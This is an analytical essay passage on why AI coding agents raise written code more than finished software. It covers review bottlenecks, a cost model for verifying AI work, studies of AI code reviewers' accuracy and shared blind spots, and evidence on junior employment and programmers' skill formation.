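Suppose that only one senior engineer at the clinic knows the booking code well enough to review it, and she can read 12 drafts a week. Each change needs an average of 1.2 drafts before approval, so the team finishes 10 changes a week. Agents then let the team write 20 changes a week. If every change is approved on its first draft, the team finishes 12, so doubling the code written raises finished work by only 20%, even with nothing wrong with the agents' judgement. If the agents' changes need 1.5 drafts on average, the team finishes only 8, fewer than before it used agents.

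Low pass-through alone therefore can't prove that models have a judgement gap. It has at least five possible causes, which make different predictions:

| Explanation | What we should see if it is right |
|---|---|
| AI work needs more correction | More comments and revisions for changes of the same size |
| Human review capacity is fixed | Longer waits, even for changes with nothing wrong |
| Companies are slow to reorganise | Gains that grow as people change how they work, even with the same models |
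| Releases come later than code | Output that catches up after a delay |
| There is too little demand | More software on offer without more use |

**More correction** is the explanation with the most direct support in the company data. A longer queue explains why engineers wait for a reviewer, but not why the reviewer then comments more. In the November version of Chen and Stratton's paper, the active part of a review takes 58.5% longer and each change receives 38.6% more comments, according to Woodruff. In the August version, a larger share of changes need revision. Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026) adds that requests for changes nearly doubled while pull requests stayed the same size, so larger pull requests don't explain the increase. An early version looked more favourable, and Jellyfish reported then that code quality did not seem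 to be suffering.

But reviewers may have become stricter. One engineer interviewed by Chen and Stratton said that after AI-written changes caused outages, the company required a senior engineer to approve all AI-generated code. Reviewers may also ask more questions when the person submitting a change didn't write it and can't explain it. METR's blind reviews avoid both problems, and maintainers still would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests, though the models were older.

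If agents' drafts are worse, the cause may be something other than poor judgement. An agent may not know about a decision the team made in a meeting, or an engineer under pressure to produce more may submit drafts without reading them. Chen and Stratton's data can show that a change went back for revision, but the reason would be in the reviewer's comments. Sorting those comments into wrong behaviour, missing context and bad design would be a much better test of the judgement gap than another estimate of pass-through.

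In the November data, changes waited 59.9% longer for a reviewer. Companies can't easily fix this by hiring, because reviewers tend to be people who already know the code. According to Woodruff, such people did 82.8% of reviews, but would have done only 17.2% if reviewers had been chosen at random. Pipeline Mag describes a project where the only person who could approve changes, a senior engineer, looked at a junior colleague's work about once a week.

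Still, companies can add some review capacity. Chen and Stratton estimate that companies cut the labour they spend on coding by 22.7% and increased the labour they spend on review by 43.4%. At the company that doubled its pull requests, the total volume tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half. It coped mainly by automating review. The share of changes reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%, while the share with any human review fell from 89% to 68%. The share on which a human reviewer commented fell from about 39% to 21%. The amount of correction a company records may therefore depend on how many changes people still examine closely, as well as on the code.

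In Chen and Stratton's simulations, software output rises by 57.8% by 2031 and then levels off if review continues at its current pace, but rises by 341.4% if review speeds up as fast as coding. The higher figure presumably requires fast reviews to be about as reliable as today's slow ones.

New technology often requires companies to change how they work before it pays off. McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that AI in American factories initially lowered productivity and profits, especially in older businesses, and brought gains only later. Their data are from 2017 and 2021, so the findings concern industrial systems rather than coding agents. The people Anthropic interviewed at 58 companies said the most valuable uses of AI often involved reorganising roles around it. All 58 companies were Anthropic's customers, and some may have credited AI with gains that came from the reorganisation.

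Evidence from software is mixed on whether gains come from people learning to use AI or from better models. At the company that doubled its pull requests, a developer's output rose by only about 12% on first using AI and then grew with further use, which suggests that people had to learn. But the open-source study points to better models. Among people who adopted Claude Code within three weeks of its launch, the effect on commits levelled off for months and then rose sharply when a new model, Opus 4.5, came out. The study of the company found no such jump, but hardly anyone there was still working without AI by then, so there were few people to compare with. Both studies measured how much code people wrote, so neither shows whether reorganisation would get more of it released.

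Anthropic is one company that has reorganised extensively. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report that the company produces more code per person, closes more sales per salesperson and processes more contracts. Sales are about as close to final output as a company can measure, but Anthropic's would probably have grown anyway because demand for its models was rising so fast. Human attention still became the bottleneck. Non-technical employees would need half the working week to read everything their agents produced.

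**Delay before release.** In the open-source study, the effect on releases built up gradually after adoption, whereas the effect on commits jumped. Some of the shortfall at 30 weeks may therefore be work that had not yet been released. The rise in the company estimate between August and November also fits a delay, but better agents could explain it equally well.

A fixed delay can't keep pass-through low for long, though. If every change takes three weeks longer to reach users, finished work falls behind for three weeks and then arrives at the new, faster rate. For pass-through to stay low, the queue must keep growing, people must abandon some of the work, or the extra code must add little to the product. Researchers could test this by checking whether releases catch up with written code at the companies that adopted agents first. But those companies keep getting better agents, so if releases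 did catch up, it would be hard to tell what caused it.

**Lack of demand.** The flat usage in the app stores fits this explanation best. People have limited time for apps, so twice as many new ones may just divide the same usage among more apps. Lack of demand is less likely to explain what happens inside companies, because it gives reviewers no reason to request more changes. A company that had run out of useful things to build would also see its list of requests shrink. Chen and Stratton's Jira data might show whether this happens, since they record engineers' progress on tasks.

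When an app fails, it is hard to tell whether the cause was weak demand or poor judgement. People may not have had time for another app, or the app may have been a bad idea, in which case the poor judgement may well have been a person's rather than an agent's. Agents make apps easier to build, so people now publish ideas they would once have dropped as not worth the effort. A clinic that used to choose carefully between a cancel button and a text reminder might now build both, along with three other features that patients don't use.

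## The cost of checking AI work

Reviews inside software firms now take longer, and a firm with a growing review queue has to decide how much AI work to check. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, build a theory of the whole economy around this decision. They argue that once machines can do most tasks cheaply, people's capacity to verify the results will limit growth.

### Two costs

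The model gives each task $i$ a cost of automating it and a cost of verifying the result. The cost of automating it is

$$c_A(i) = \frac{\mathcal{H}_i}{K_C\,(A + K_{IP})}$$

where $\mathcal{H}_i$ stands for how much someone has to measure to do the task well, $K_C$ is computing power, $A$ is public knowledge and $K_{IP}$ is a firm's private knowledge. Doubling computing power halves this cost for every task. The cost of verifying the result is

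$$c_H(i) = w \cdot \frac{t_{fb}(i)}{S_{nm}}$$

where $t_{fb}$ is how long the truth about the result takes to emerge, $S_{nm}$ is the checker's experience and $w$ is the checker's wage, which rises with experience. Computing power does not appear in this formula.

Suppose $t_{fb}$ is two hours for a change to the clinic's booking system. A senior engineer with an $S_{nm}$ of 2 and a wage of $150 an hour can check it in one hour, for $150. A junior with an $S_{nm}$ of 0.5 and a wage of $60 an hour would need four hours, for $240, so the senior engineer is cheaper despite the higher wage. If demand for reviewers causes the senior engineer's wage to triple, the same check costs $450. Catalini and colleagues also expect experience to become scarcer, because automating beginners' work removes the practice that produces experts.

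The formula is less convincing when feedback is slow. If it takes two years to find out whether a design works, the formula counts two years of the checker's time, adjusted for experience, although nobody spends that long checking. Catalini and colleagues justify this by arguing that the checker remains liable for an undetected error throughout the wait. That makes sense for an investor with money at stake, but it probably exaggerates the cost of checking a software design that the team can still change.

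A firm automates a task when $c_A$ is below the wage of a person who could do it. It can afford to check the result when $c_H$ is below $B$, the most it is willing to pay for a check. This gives four cases, which the paper names as follows:

| | Check affordable ($c_H < B$) | Check too expensive ($c_H \ge B$) |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cheaper ($c_A < w$) | Agent works, person checks ("Safe Industrial Zone") | Agent works, nobody checks ("Runaway Risk Zone") |
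| Person cheaper ($c_A \ge w$) | Person works, others can check ("Human Artisan Zone") | Person works, others rely on trust ("Pure Tacit Zone") |

The share of tasks in the top-left cell is $s_v$, the verifiable share. The paper measures danger by the "measurability gap", $\Delta m = m_A - m_H$, where $m_A$ is the share of tasks that are cheap to automate and $m_H$ the share that are affordable to check. This gap can hide unchecked work. If 30% of tasks are in the Runaway Risk Zone and another 30% are in the Human Artisan Zone, the two cancel out and the gap is zero, even though the tasks in the Runaway Risk Zone go unchecked. The difference $m_A - s_v$ measures unchecked work directly.

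The model also counts only verified agent work as useful:

$$L_m = T_m + s_v L_a$$

Here $L_m$ is the economy's capacity for measurable work, $T_m$ is the time people spend on it and $L_a$ is the agents' potential labour. This seems too strict, because most unchecked work may still be right. The difference between unchecked work and wrong work matters to a firm deciding whether to skip the check.

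### When skipping the check pays

The willingness to pay, $B$, depends on what a mistake would cost the firm. If a fraction $q$ of an agent's changes are wrong, a check catches a share $r$ of those, and each wrong change costs the firm $d$, then a check is worth

$$B = r\,q\,d$$

to the firm. If each wrong change also costs other people $e$, the check is worth $r\,q\,(d + e)$ to everyone together. When its cost lies between these two amounts, the firm saves money by skipping a check that would be worth paying for overall.

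Say an agent changes how the clinic calculates cancellation fees. These numbers are again only illustrative. The agent costs $10 and gets the change wrong 5% of the time. A mistake costs the clinic $1,000 and its patients $9,000. A senior engineer's check costs $150 and catches 80% of mistakes. A person could write the change for $400, with a 1% chance of a mistake. The expected costs are:

| Choice | Clinic pays | Patients pay | Total |
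|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Agent, unchecked | $60 | $450 | $510 |
| Agent, checked | $170 | $90 | $260 |
| Person | $410 | $90 | $500 |

The check costs $150 but is worth only $40 to the clinic, so the clinic won't pay for it, even though checking would save the clinic and its patients $250 in total. Economists call a cost that falls on people outside a decision an externality. Catalini and colleagues call this one the "Trojan Horse" externality because unchecked work can look fine while doing hidden harm.

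They propose liability as one remedy. If the clinic had to compensate patients in full for a wrong fee, the checked agent would be its cheapest choice. If the agent's work couldn't be checked, the clinic would give the job to a person for $500, because the unchecked agent would cost $510 including compensation. But liability works only if patients notice the wrong fee and can trace it to the clinic. Skipping the check can also be right for everyone. A mistake in the colour of a staff page costs patients nothing, so a $150 check would waste money.

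### Costs passed to maintainers and reviewers

In open-source software, the person who submits a change and the person who checks it usually have separate budgets. The curl project, which maintains a widely used tool for transferring data, used to pay outsiders who reported security holes. According to *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (Xu, Medappa and Tunc, 2026), it ended these payments in January 2026 after a surge of poor AI-written reports. A sender could use AI to produce a report quickly in the hope of payment, but the maintainers had to investigate it even if it was worthless.

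In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries with code review experience. Their willingness to review an AI-written change depended on whether it had a limited scope, a reason that fitted the project, evidence beyond automatic tests, and a person who would answer questions and maintain the code later. Reviewers therefore don't necessarily object to AI itself. Rahman and colleagues use the term "reviewability debt" for the work that falls on reviewers when a change lacks these things.

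Some of the cost may fall on newcomers. In a study of 294 repositories cited by Rahman and colleagues, Afroz and others estimate that the merge rate for one-time contributors' changes was 18% lower than it would otherwise have been. Maintainers may have become more suspicious of strangers, or the strangers' changes may have become worse. Some projects have responded with AI policies, which Hora and Robbes found in 118 of the 1,000 most-starred GitHub repositories. Of these, 78% allow AI-assisted contributions, 74% require human involvement and 51% require disclosure.

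The burden is also uneven. *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) examines 33,707 pull requests by agents and finds that projects merged 28.3% of them instantly, though an instant merge may mean that nobody looked closely. Agents often abandoned other pull requests when reviewers gave subjective feedback. A simple model, using clues such as file types and the size of the change, could predict which pull requests would take the most effort to review. The 20% it flagged included 69% of the high-effort ones, so projects can easily decide where to spend their reviewers' time.

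Academic reviewers face a similar problem. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, had about 800 submissions in both 2025 and 2026, and lists 1,665 for 2027. Its committee has 99 members, so even with only one reviewer per paper, the load has risen from about 8 papers per member to 17. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* attributes the problem to AI tools that let people write papers on important problems without understanding them. The committee had thought it reasonable to expect 1,200 to 1,600 submissions, but the total exceeded that despite a limit of five papers per author.

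STOC now makes authors do more of the work. Submissions are public and carry the authors' names, and STOC's *Author Video Instructions* require a human author to explain each paper in a video of 20 to 30 minutes. The conference treats a paper without a video as withdrawn. Reviewers don't have to watch the videos, which would total 555 hours for 1,665 papers at 20 minutes each, but they may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor.

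Recording such a talk is fairly easy for someone who understands the proof and much harder for someone who doesn't. The filter is imperfect because authors may use AI to prepare the slides and could rehearse an explanation they barely follow. The extra papers in the doubled total aren't necessarily bad, but the committee still has to choose among them.

### Work beyond the checker's own skill

People who use AI sometimes have to check its work without the experience to do so. Choudhuri, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, asked Microsoft developers in August what AI let them do at work that they couldn't do before. Of the 331 whose answers they analysed, 45% described doing familiar work faster and 36.9% described work that had been out of reach. The second group includes the 24.2% of all respondents who took on work beyond their own skill, knowledge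 or capacity. One developer who had been limited to the back end, the part of a system that users don't see, could now work on the whole system.

In the Catalini model, such a developer has a low $S_{nm}$ for the new work, so checking it becomes more expensive while producing it becomes cheaper. A back-end engineer can see that an AI-written page loads, but may not know to test whether a blind patient can use it.

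The survey is only indirect evidence of this problem. The 24.2% includes people who lacked only time, such as those doing work that would once have needed two engineers. Nobody tested whether the developers could judge the results. Also, 35.3% of respondents described understanding or learning things faster with AI, which could make them better at checking its work. Only 8.9% of the developers invited replied, and those most enthusiastic about AI may have been more likely to reply.

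Choudhuri and colleagues warn of "hollow orchestrators", developers who approve work they can no longer judge. One respondent worried about missing more of the AI's errors as their own knowledge went stale. The survey doesn't measure how many developers are in this position.

### How much AI reviewers catch

If an AI reviewer could do the senior engineer's check for a few cents, $c_H$ would fall along with $c_A$ and most of this problem would disappear. *The End of Code Review* argues for replacing human reviewers partly because SWE-bench scores rose from about 1.7% for an early GPT-4 system to over 70% for the best agents by late 2025. But SWE-bench tests whether an agent can write a fix, and an agent that writes good fixes may still miss faults in someone else's fix.

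In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) had three Claude 5.5 models each review the same 90 agent-written patches for Django, a framework for building websites. All the patches had passed the benchmark's original tests, but 55 were marked wrong after stronger tests and a later check of the labels. The reviewers could read the code, run it and write their own tests. Each model reviewed every patch at three effort settings, which control how much work it does before answering.

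| Reviewer and effort | Wrong patches accepted | Correct patches rejected | Cost per review |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Opus 5.5, low | 67% | 6% | $0.044 |
| Opus 5.5, medium | 47% | 6% | $0.095 |
| Opus 5.5, high | 45% | 6% | $0.120 |
| Sonnet 5.5, high | 49% | 9% | $0.047 |
| Haiku 5.5, low | 78% | 6% | $0.002 |
| Haiku 5.5, high | 51% | 11% | $0.008 |

The stronger tests reject about one in six Django patches that pass the original ones. At that rate, about 167 of every 1,000 such patches are wrong. Opus at high effort would catch about 91 of these, but it would also reject about 48 correct patches. Checking all 1,000 would cost $120, a low price for raising the share of accepted patches that are correct from 83% to 91%, though about 76 wrong patches would still be accepted.

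The models may be better than these figures suggest. For 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the original request may not have required the behaviour that the stronger test checks, so accepting them could have been reasonable. But Opus seemed to have memorised many of the official Django fixes, which makes the results harder to apply to private code. Two of the three researchers work for Trust My Bot, whose software uses this kind of AI review.

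AI reviewers can also be too strict. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) summarises a test by Mahmud in which twelve current models reviewed hardware designs. The models rejected between 2% and 59% of correct designs, while all but one missed at most 3.5% of faulty ones. Shen and colleagues used only patches that had already passed a set of tests, so the errors in those patches were probably harder to find. An AI reviewer's error rate on one kind of work is therefore a poor guide to its error rate on another.

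Even a mediocre AI reviewer would change the clinic's decision. Suppose it costs 12 cents and catches half the mistakes in the fee calculation. The clinic's expected cost falls from $60 to about $35, so it would pay for the review. The patients' expected cost falls from $450 to $225, which brings the total to about $260, the same as with the engineer's check. Adding the engineer as well would lower the total to about $210 if she still caught 80% of the remaining mistakes, but her check would be worth only $20 to the clinic, down from $40. Cheap AI review reduces the harm, but it also makes the clinic less willing to pay for the human check that would reduce it further.

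### Whether reviewers share the writer's blind spots

Catalini and colleagues warn that using AI to verify AI creates false confidence, because the two may share blind spots. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) makes the same argument about models from one family, which have similar training. If two reviewers each miss a share $m$ of errors, the share that both miss is

$$m^2 + \rho\,m(1-m)$$

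where $\rho$ is the correlation between their misses. With $m$ at 45%, two independent reviewers would both miss 20% of errors. With a correlation of 0.5 they would miss 33%, and with perfect correlation the second reviewer would add nothing.

A coding experiment suggests that AI errors overlap. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) had agents write the same missile-defence program using different models and programming languages. They ran the 48 versions that passed an initial screening on a million test inputs. At least two versions failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if errors were independent. Many versions made the same geometric mistake, drawing a circle through three points when the task called for the smallest circle containing them. A reviewer with the same misunderstanding would presumably approve the code.

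Overlap isn't unique to AI, since a 1986 experiment with 27 human programmers found it in the same program. A second opinion still helped despite the overlap. When Ron and colleagues combined versions in threes and took a majority vote, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131.

A model can also find faults in its own code. In *Broken by Default* (2026), models reviewed 89 samples of their own code, all with proven security holes, and flagged 70. Because every sample was faulty, the test can't show how many false alarms the models would raise on sound code. But it does show that a model may write faults that it can detect on review, so a separate review can help even when the same model does it.

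Some evidence suggests that a second review finds more errors when a different model does it. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and writing. Two reviews by the model that had produced the work found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by another found 56.7%. The mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the best outside model, so the gain may have come from using a stronger reviewer rather than a different one. The study is small, has a single author, and used models that are no longer the newest.

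Models' favouritism towards their own code seems to be a smaller problem. *Style, Not Self* (2026) finds that this preference is weak and mostly reflects surface features. When only one of two solutions had a written description, Claude Haiku chose that one 84% of the time. A reviewer with this habit could overrate well-documented code, whoever wrote it.

### AI review in real projects

When review takes less effort, maintainers may also do more of it. Xu and colleagues compared 689 open-source maintainers who began using GitHub's AI reviewer in 2025 or early 2026 with others who had not yet used it. After adopting it, maintainers reviewed about 10% more pull requests and left 14% more comments on each. With an AI review, pull requests from people merged slightly faster, while those from automated accounts merged more slowly.

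These results don't show that the AI reviewer caused all the extra work, because maintainers may have turned it on when they expected a busy period. Also, most of the automated accounts were fixed-rule programs, not AI agents. Submissions from people jumped in the first month and later fell below the comparison group's level, while automated submissions kept rising. Even so, there is no sign in the study that AI review reduced the maintainers' total workload, although AI review may have let them handle more changes.

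Most evidence on AI reviewers is about how well they judge whether code works. Shen and colleagues told theirs not to reject a patch for its style or complexity, so a perfect score would not show that a model could tell whether the cancellation rule belonged in the booking module or the billing module. The Catalini model doesn't settle whether AI can make such judgements, because it classes any check a machine can reliably perform as execution and defines human verification as the rest. How much checking is left to people depends on whether AI reviewers can learn to judge designs, and nobody has yet tested their verdicts against what the code later cost to maintain.

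## Effects on jobs and on how programmers gain experience

### What the argument predicts

If models do well-specified tasks but people still have to judge the results, employers should want fewer people for the tasks and more for the judging. At the clinic, a junior programmer is asked to change the cancellation limit for surgery to 48 hours, and a senior engineer decides where the rule belongs and whether the change is fit to release. Demand should shift from the junior's work to the senior's, and the pay gap between them should widen because it takes years to become a senior engineer.

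The total number of programming jobs could still grow. DG Trésor, the French treasury, says that AI can replace workers in some tasks but also makes workers more productive, which can increase demand for them. Which effect is larger depends on how much more software people buy when it gets cheaper.

Suppose a feature takes 60 hours of coding and 40 hours of specifying and reviewing. Agents cut the coding to 20 hours, but the extra checking raises the rest to 50, so the feature now takes 70 hours instead of 100. If all hours cost the same, the agents cost almost nothing and the firm passes on the whole saving, the price falls by 30%. The quantity of software that customers buy is then multiplied by

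$$Q = 0.7^{-\varepsilon}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the price elasticity of demand, a measure of how strongly purchases respond to price. The table shows the hours of work for every 100 hours before agents.

| Elasticity | Coding | Specifying and reviewing | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Before agents | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 24 | 60 | 84 |
| 1 | 29 | 71 | 100 |
| 2 | 41 | 102 | 143 |
| 3.1 | 60 | 151 | 211 |

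Total hours grow if the elasticity is above 1, but coding hours don't recover until it reaches about 3.1. Between those values, programmers as a group gain work while people who mainly write code to order lose it. The thresholds are higher when software has costs besides programmers' pay. If that pay is only 70% of the price, the price falls by 21%, and total hours hold steady at an elasticity of about 1.5. Higher pay for reviewers would also offset some of the saving.

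The flat use of new apps described earlier suggests that demand for consumer software rises little when it gets cheaper. Demand inside companies may well rise more, since many firms have tasks they would automate if programmers cost less.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

The most detailed evidence on jobs comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen followed between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month at a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026 (*Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, 2026). They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, using GPT-4's ratings of how far a language model could do each occupation's tasks.

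Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three. The study's main figure combines the two:

$$1 - \frac{0.89}{1.10} \approx 19\%$$

Young people's employment in exposed jobs is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with their employment elsewhere. Their employment in exposed jobs fell by less than 19%, because the gap also reflects growth elsewhere. The comparison may also count some people twice, because a graduate who fails to get an exposed job and takes a less exposed one lowers employment in exposed jobs and raises it elsewhere. Exposed jobs made up about 57% of this age group's employment at the start, so their decline reduced the group's total employment by about 6 percentage points, while growth elsewhere added about 4. Overall, employment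 in the age group fell by 1.9%.

Older workers in the same occupations had no comparable shortfall, and employment of 35- to 49-year-olds in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10%. Firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more. Young workers became less likely to leave their jobs, and the drop was at least as large in highly exposed occupations as elsewhere. However, Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite one study with suggestive evidence of more layoffs among exposed graduates in California.

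The French pattern is similar. *Generative AI* (2026), a study for the Banque de France by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, uses administrative records of hiring and departures. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* gives the figures for 21- to 29-year-olds. Between November 2022 and March 2026, permanent hires fell by 28% in the most exposed occupations and by 7.5% in the least exposed. That comes to about 75,000 fewer hires a year. But departures from permanent jobs also fell, by 23% and 6% respectively.

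When fewer people leave, firms have fewer places to fill. If 20 people used to leave and 20 used to join a group of 100 young employees each year, the French changes for exposed jobs would mean that about 15.4 leave and 14.4 join. A 28% drop in hiring would therefore shrink the group by only one person a year. Bergeaud and colleagues also found no significant difference in total employment between firms that use AI intensively and other firms. Lower hiring is still bad for anyone looking for a first job.

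Evidence from Canada is less consistent with a large effect of AI. In a Statistics Canada study, *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence*, Mehdi and Frenette (2026) found that employment generally grew from November 2022 to December 2025 whatever an occupation's exposure to AI. They could not tell whether recent trends came from AI, the aftermath of the pandemic, rapid demographic change or trade tensions with the United States. A later Statistics Canada study found little evidence that AI was to blame for the decline in youth hiring, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. The Bank of Canada did find that the risk of unemployment had risen in highly exposed occupations since 2019, mainly because people struggled to find work. People in those occupations lost or left jobs at about the same rate as elsewhere.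 *The Weakest Link*, a report on Canada's youth labour market, attributes part of young people's trouble to the slowing economy.

### Interest rates, over-hiring, tax and education

Young people's job prospects could have worsened for several reasons unrelated to AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested some of these explanations by comparing the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI with the fifth least exposed, then adjusting for other characteristics of those occupations. The table shows the difference in employment growth between the two groups for 22- to 25-year-olds, in percentage points.

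| Adjusted for | Difference |
|---|---:|
| Nothing | −17.9 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 |
| Remote work | −15.2 |
| Share of college graduates | −9.1 |
| All three | −8.0 |

Google economists attributed the original result to interest rates, according to Fortune (2026). American rates began rising in March 2022, shortly before ChatGPT appeared. Adjusting for rates barely changes the result, but the adjustment relies on how occupations responded to rate changes before 2020 and mostly captures effects on industries that make goods, so it could miss an effect on office work. The timing is better evidence against this explanation, because the gap kept widening after rates had stabilised and begun to fall.

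The timing is also evidence against firms only correcting for hiring too many people during the pandemic. Young people's employment in the most exposed occupations rose about 13 points relative to the least exposed by mid-2020, and by November 2022 it had returned to roughly its pre-pandemic level. A correction should have ended there, but relative employment fell about another 17 points.

A change in American tax law is a possible cause of the gap in software. From 2022, companies could no longer immediately deduct the cost of developing software, which made programmers more expensive in the short run. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues found much the same gap when they excluded computer occupations, and only a slightly smaller one when they excluded technology firms. So neither the tax change nor over-hiring by technology companies can explain the gap across the economy.

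But removing programmers from the data can't show why their prospects changed. Higher interest rates, the tax rule, the end of a hiring boom and better AI all affected them within a few years. This makes it harder to attribute a decline in junior programming jobs to AI than a decline in, say, junior customer-service jobs, even though the technical case for automation is strongest in programming.

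Adjusting for the share of graduates changes the estimate most, halving it and leaving it only weakly significant. With all three adjustments, the estimate could be due to chance. One possible reason is that disrupted schooling left recent graduates less prepared. Another is that AI is best at replacing what people learn in formal education, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's real effect. Among occupations with few graduates, the most exposed still lost young workers while the least exposed gained them, so worse schooling probably doesn't fully explain the difference.

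The ADP data may also overstate the national change, since the firms in it are larger than average and employ more people in exposed occupations. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was 13.2 percentage points in the ADP data but 2.2 in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, and the 2.2 could be due to chance. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive and do not claim to have measured AI's effect. AI probably explains some of the fall in hiring, but 19% looks more like an upper estimate than a best guess.

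### Programmers' jobs and pay by seniority

In Canada, the jobs that involve the most coding grew overall between late 2022 and the end of 2025. The growth was concentrated among people aged 30 to 49, while employment of coders under 30 stagnated, according to redim.ca's summary of a study by Mehdi and Frenette. Signal49's *AI on the Horizon* adds that hiring for these jobs declined sharply. This roughly fits the argument that experienced programmers will have more work and beginners will have fewer openings.

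By contrast, INSEE's *With the rise of generative artificial intelligence, digital investment is contributing more* (2026) reports falling employment in the IT industry in both France and the United States. This suggests demand for software has not grown enough to offset whatever is reducing employment, though the industry employs many people besides programmers. Chen and Stratton found no significant change in engineers' employment at companies that adopted agents.

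The predicted pay gap has not appeared. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in pay trends by age or exposure to AI. Pay for software developers aged 22 to 25 grew somewhat faster than for older developers after ChatGPT's release, though the difference has since shrunk. Firms may have stopped hiring the juniors they would have paid least, which would raise average junior pay without giving anyone a rise. The data also cover only base salary and omit bonuses and shares, which matter a great deal in senior technology jobs. Salaries tend to adjust slowly too, but after three and a half years one might expect some sign of a widening gap. Its absence is mild evidence against a large increase in the value of senior judgement.

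Two effects may cancel out. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite work by Autor and Thompson on jobs that technology takes over only in part. If the technology takes the easy part, the job needs more expertise, so fewer people can do it and pay may rise. If it takes the expert part, pay may fall. PwC's *2026 Global AI Jobs Barometer*, based on more than a billion job advertisements worldwide, describes a similar split. In its French results, jobs where AI does the basic work are thriving, and jobs where AI takes on the complex work are falling behind. PwC, a consultancy, classifies jobs by which tasks AI takes over, but a complex task can still be easy to check, as mathematical proofs are.

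### Exposure and checkability

All these studies sort jobs by some measure of exposure to AI. The argument implies something narrower, that among equally exposed jobs, the ones with easily checked work should lose the most beginners. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI may be automating the checkable tasks that used to justify hiring beginners, but they don't measure checkability.

Their closest substitute comes from Anthropic's records of how people use Claude. Anthropic classifies some uses as "automative", where the model does the task for the person, and others as "augmentative", where the two work together. An increase of one standard deviation in an occupation's automation score was associated with employment growth 9.8 percentage points lower for workers aged 22 to 25 and 3.6 points lower for those aged 26 to 30. The same increase in the augmentation score was associated with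 growth 2.4 points higher for workers aged 41 to 49. Exposure alone would not obviously produce this pattern, so it is some of the better evidence that AI is involved.

People may well hand over tasks more readily when they can check the results, but they also hand over tasks that they find boring or where a mistake does no harm. The automation score therefore mixes checkability with these other factors.

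They also distinguish codified knowledge, which people can learn from textbooks and written procedures, from tacit knowledge, which comes with practice. Entry-level employment grew more slowly in occupations that rely on codified knowledge, and experienced workers' employment grew faster in occupations that rely on tacit knowledge. Only the second result holds after adjusting for education. This distinction is close to the idea of taste but not to checkability, since mathematics and law both count as codified, although a program can check a proof in seconds and a contract clause may go untested until there is a lawsuit.

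The French list of exposed jobs has the same problem. It includes data-entry-style work such as word processing, but also translators and journalists, whose work has no easy and reliable check. If hiring fell as much for translators as for typists, that would weaken the checkability argument, but a single figure for all exposed jobs doesn't show whether it did.

The timing also fits poorly with training on verifiable rewards as the main cause. The gap is now 19%, but by the same measure it had already reached 15% in July 2025, when AI developers had been using such training heavily for less than a year and coding agents were still new. Most of the gap must therefore have other causes, which could include earlier chatbots. The new training may have contributed to the later widening, but the earlier trend could equally have continued without it.

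Researchers could test this directly. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink's index of how well reinforcement learning suits each occupation includes a separate score for how firmly someone can verify the result. Researchers could add that score to the ADP analysis, alongside exposure and education, to see whether young people's employment fell more where verification is easier. Ideally, they would use data from 2025 onwards, when the training could plausibly have made a difference.

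### How programmers acquire judgement

Fewer junior jobs today could mean fewer people with good judgement later. A junior who copies the clinic's two-hour limit into eleven places, and later spends a day finding them all, doesn't need a rule about duplication, because they made the choice, saw the result later and had to trace the trouble back to it. This kind of slow feedback is hard to turn into a training reward for a model.

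Agents can interrupt this in two ways. A firm may not hire the junior, or the junior may get the job but leave both the original code and the later repair to an agent. In the second case nobody loses a day to the repair, so the junior may never find out that the first version was a mistake. Catalini and colleagues expect experienced checkers to become scarcer because of this loss of practice.

Any shortage of senior engineers would take a long time to show. Suppose a country has 100 senior engineers who each spend 25 years in senior jobs, so four leave every year and four juniors replace them. If firms start hiring 20% fewer juniors and it takes five years to train one, the number of seniors stays the same for five years. After that, only 3.2 juniors qualify each year, so the total falls by 0.8 a year. Fifteen years after the hiring cut, there are still 92 seniors. Today's employment figures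 therefore can't confirm or rule out a future shortage, and better models may make a shortage irrelevant before it happens.

### Trials of learning with AI

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports an Anthropic trial that gives the most direct evidence on programmers. In the trial, 52 mostly junior programmers were asked to complete tasks with a Python library that was new to them. Half, chosen at random, could use an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group scored 50% on average and the others 67%, with the widest gap on questions about debugging (finding and fixing faults in code). The AI group finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance.

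The debugging result makes sense because people working without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them. It also matters for code review, since someone who can't find a fault in a short piece of code will struggle to find one in an agent's pull request. Anthropic sells coding tools, so it had no commercial reason to want this result.

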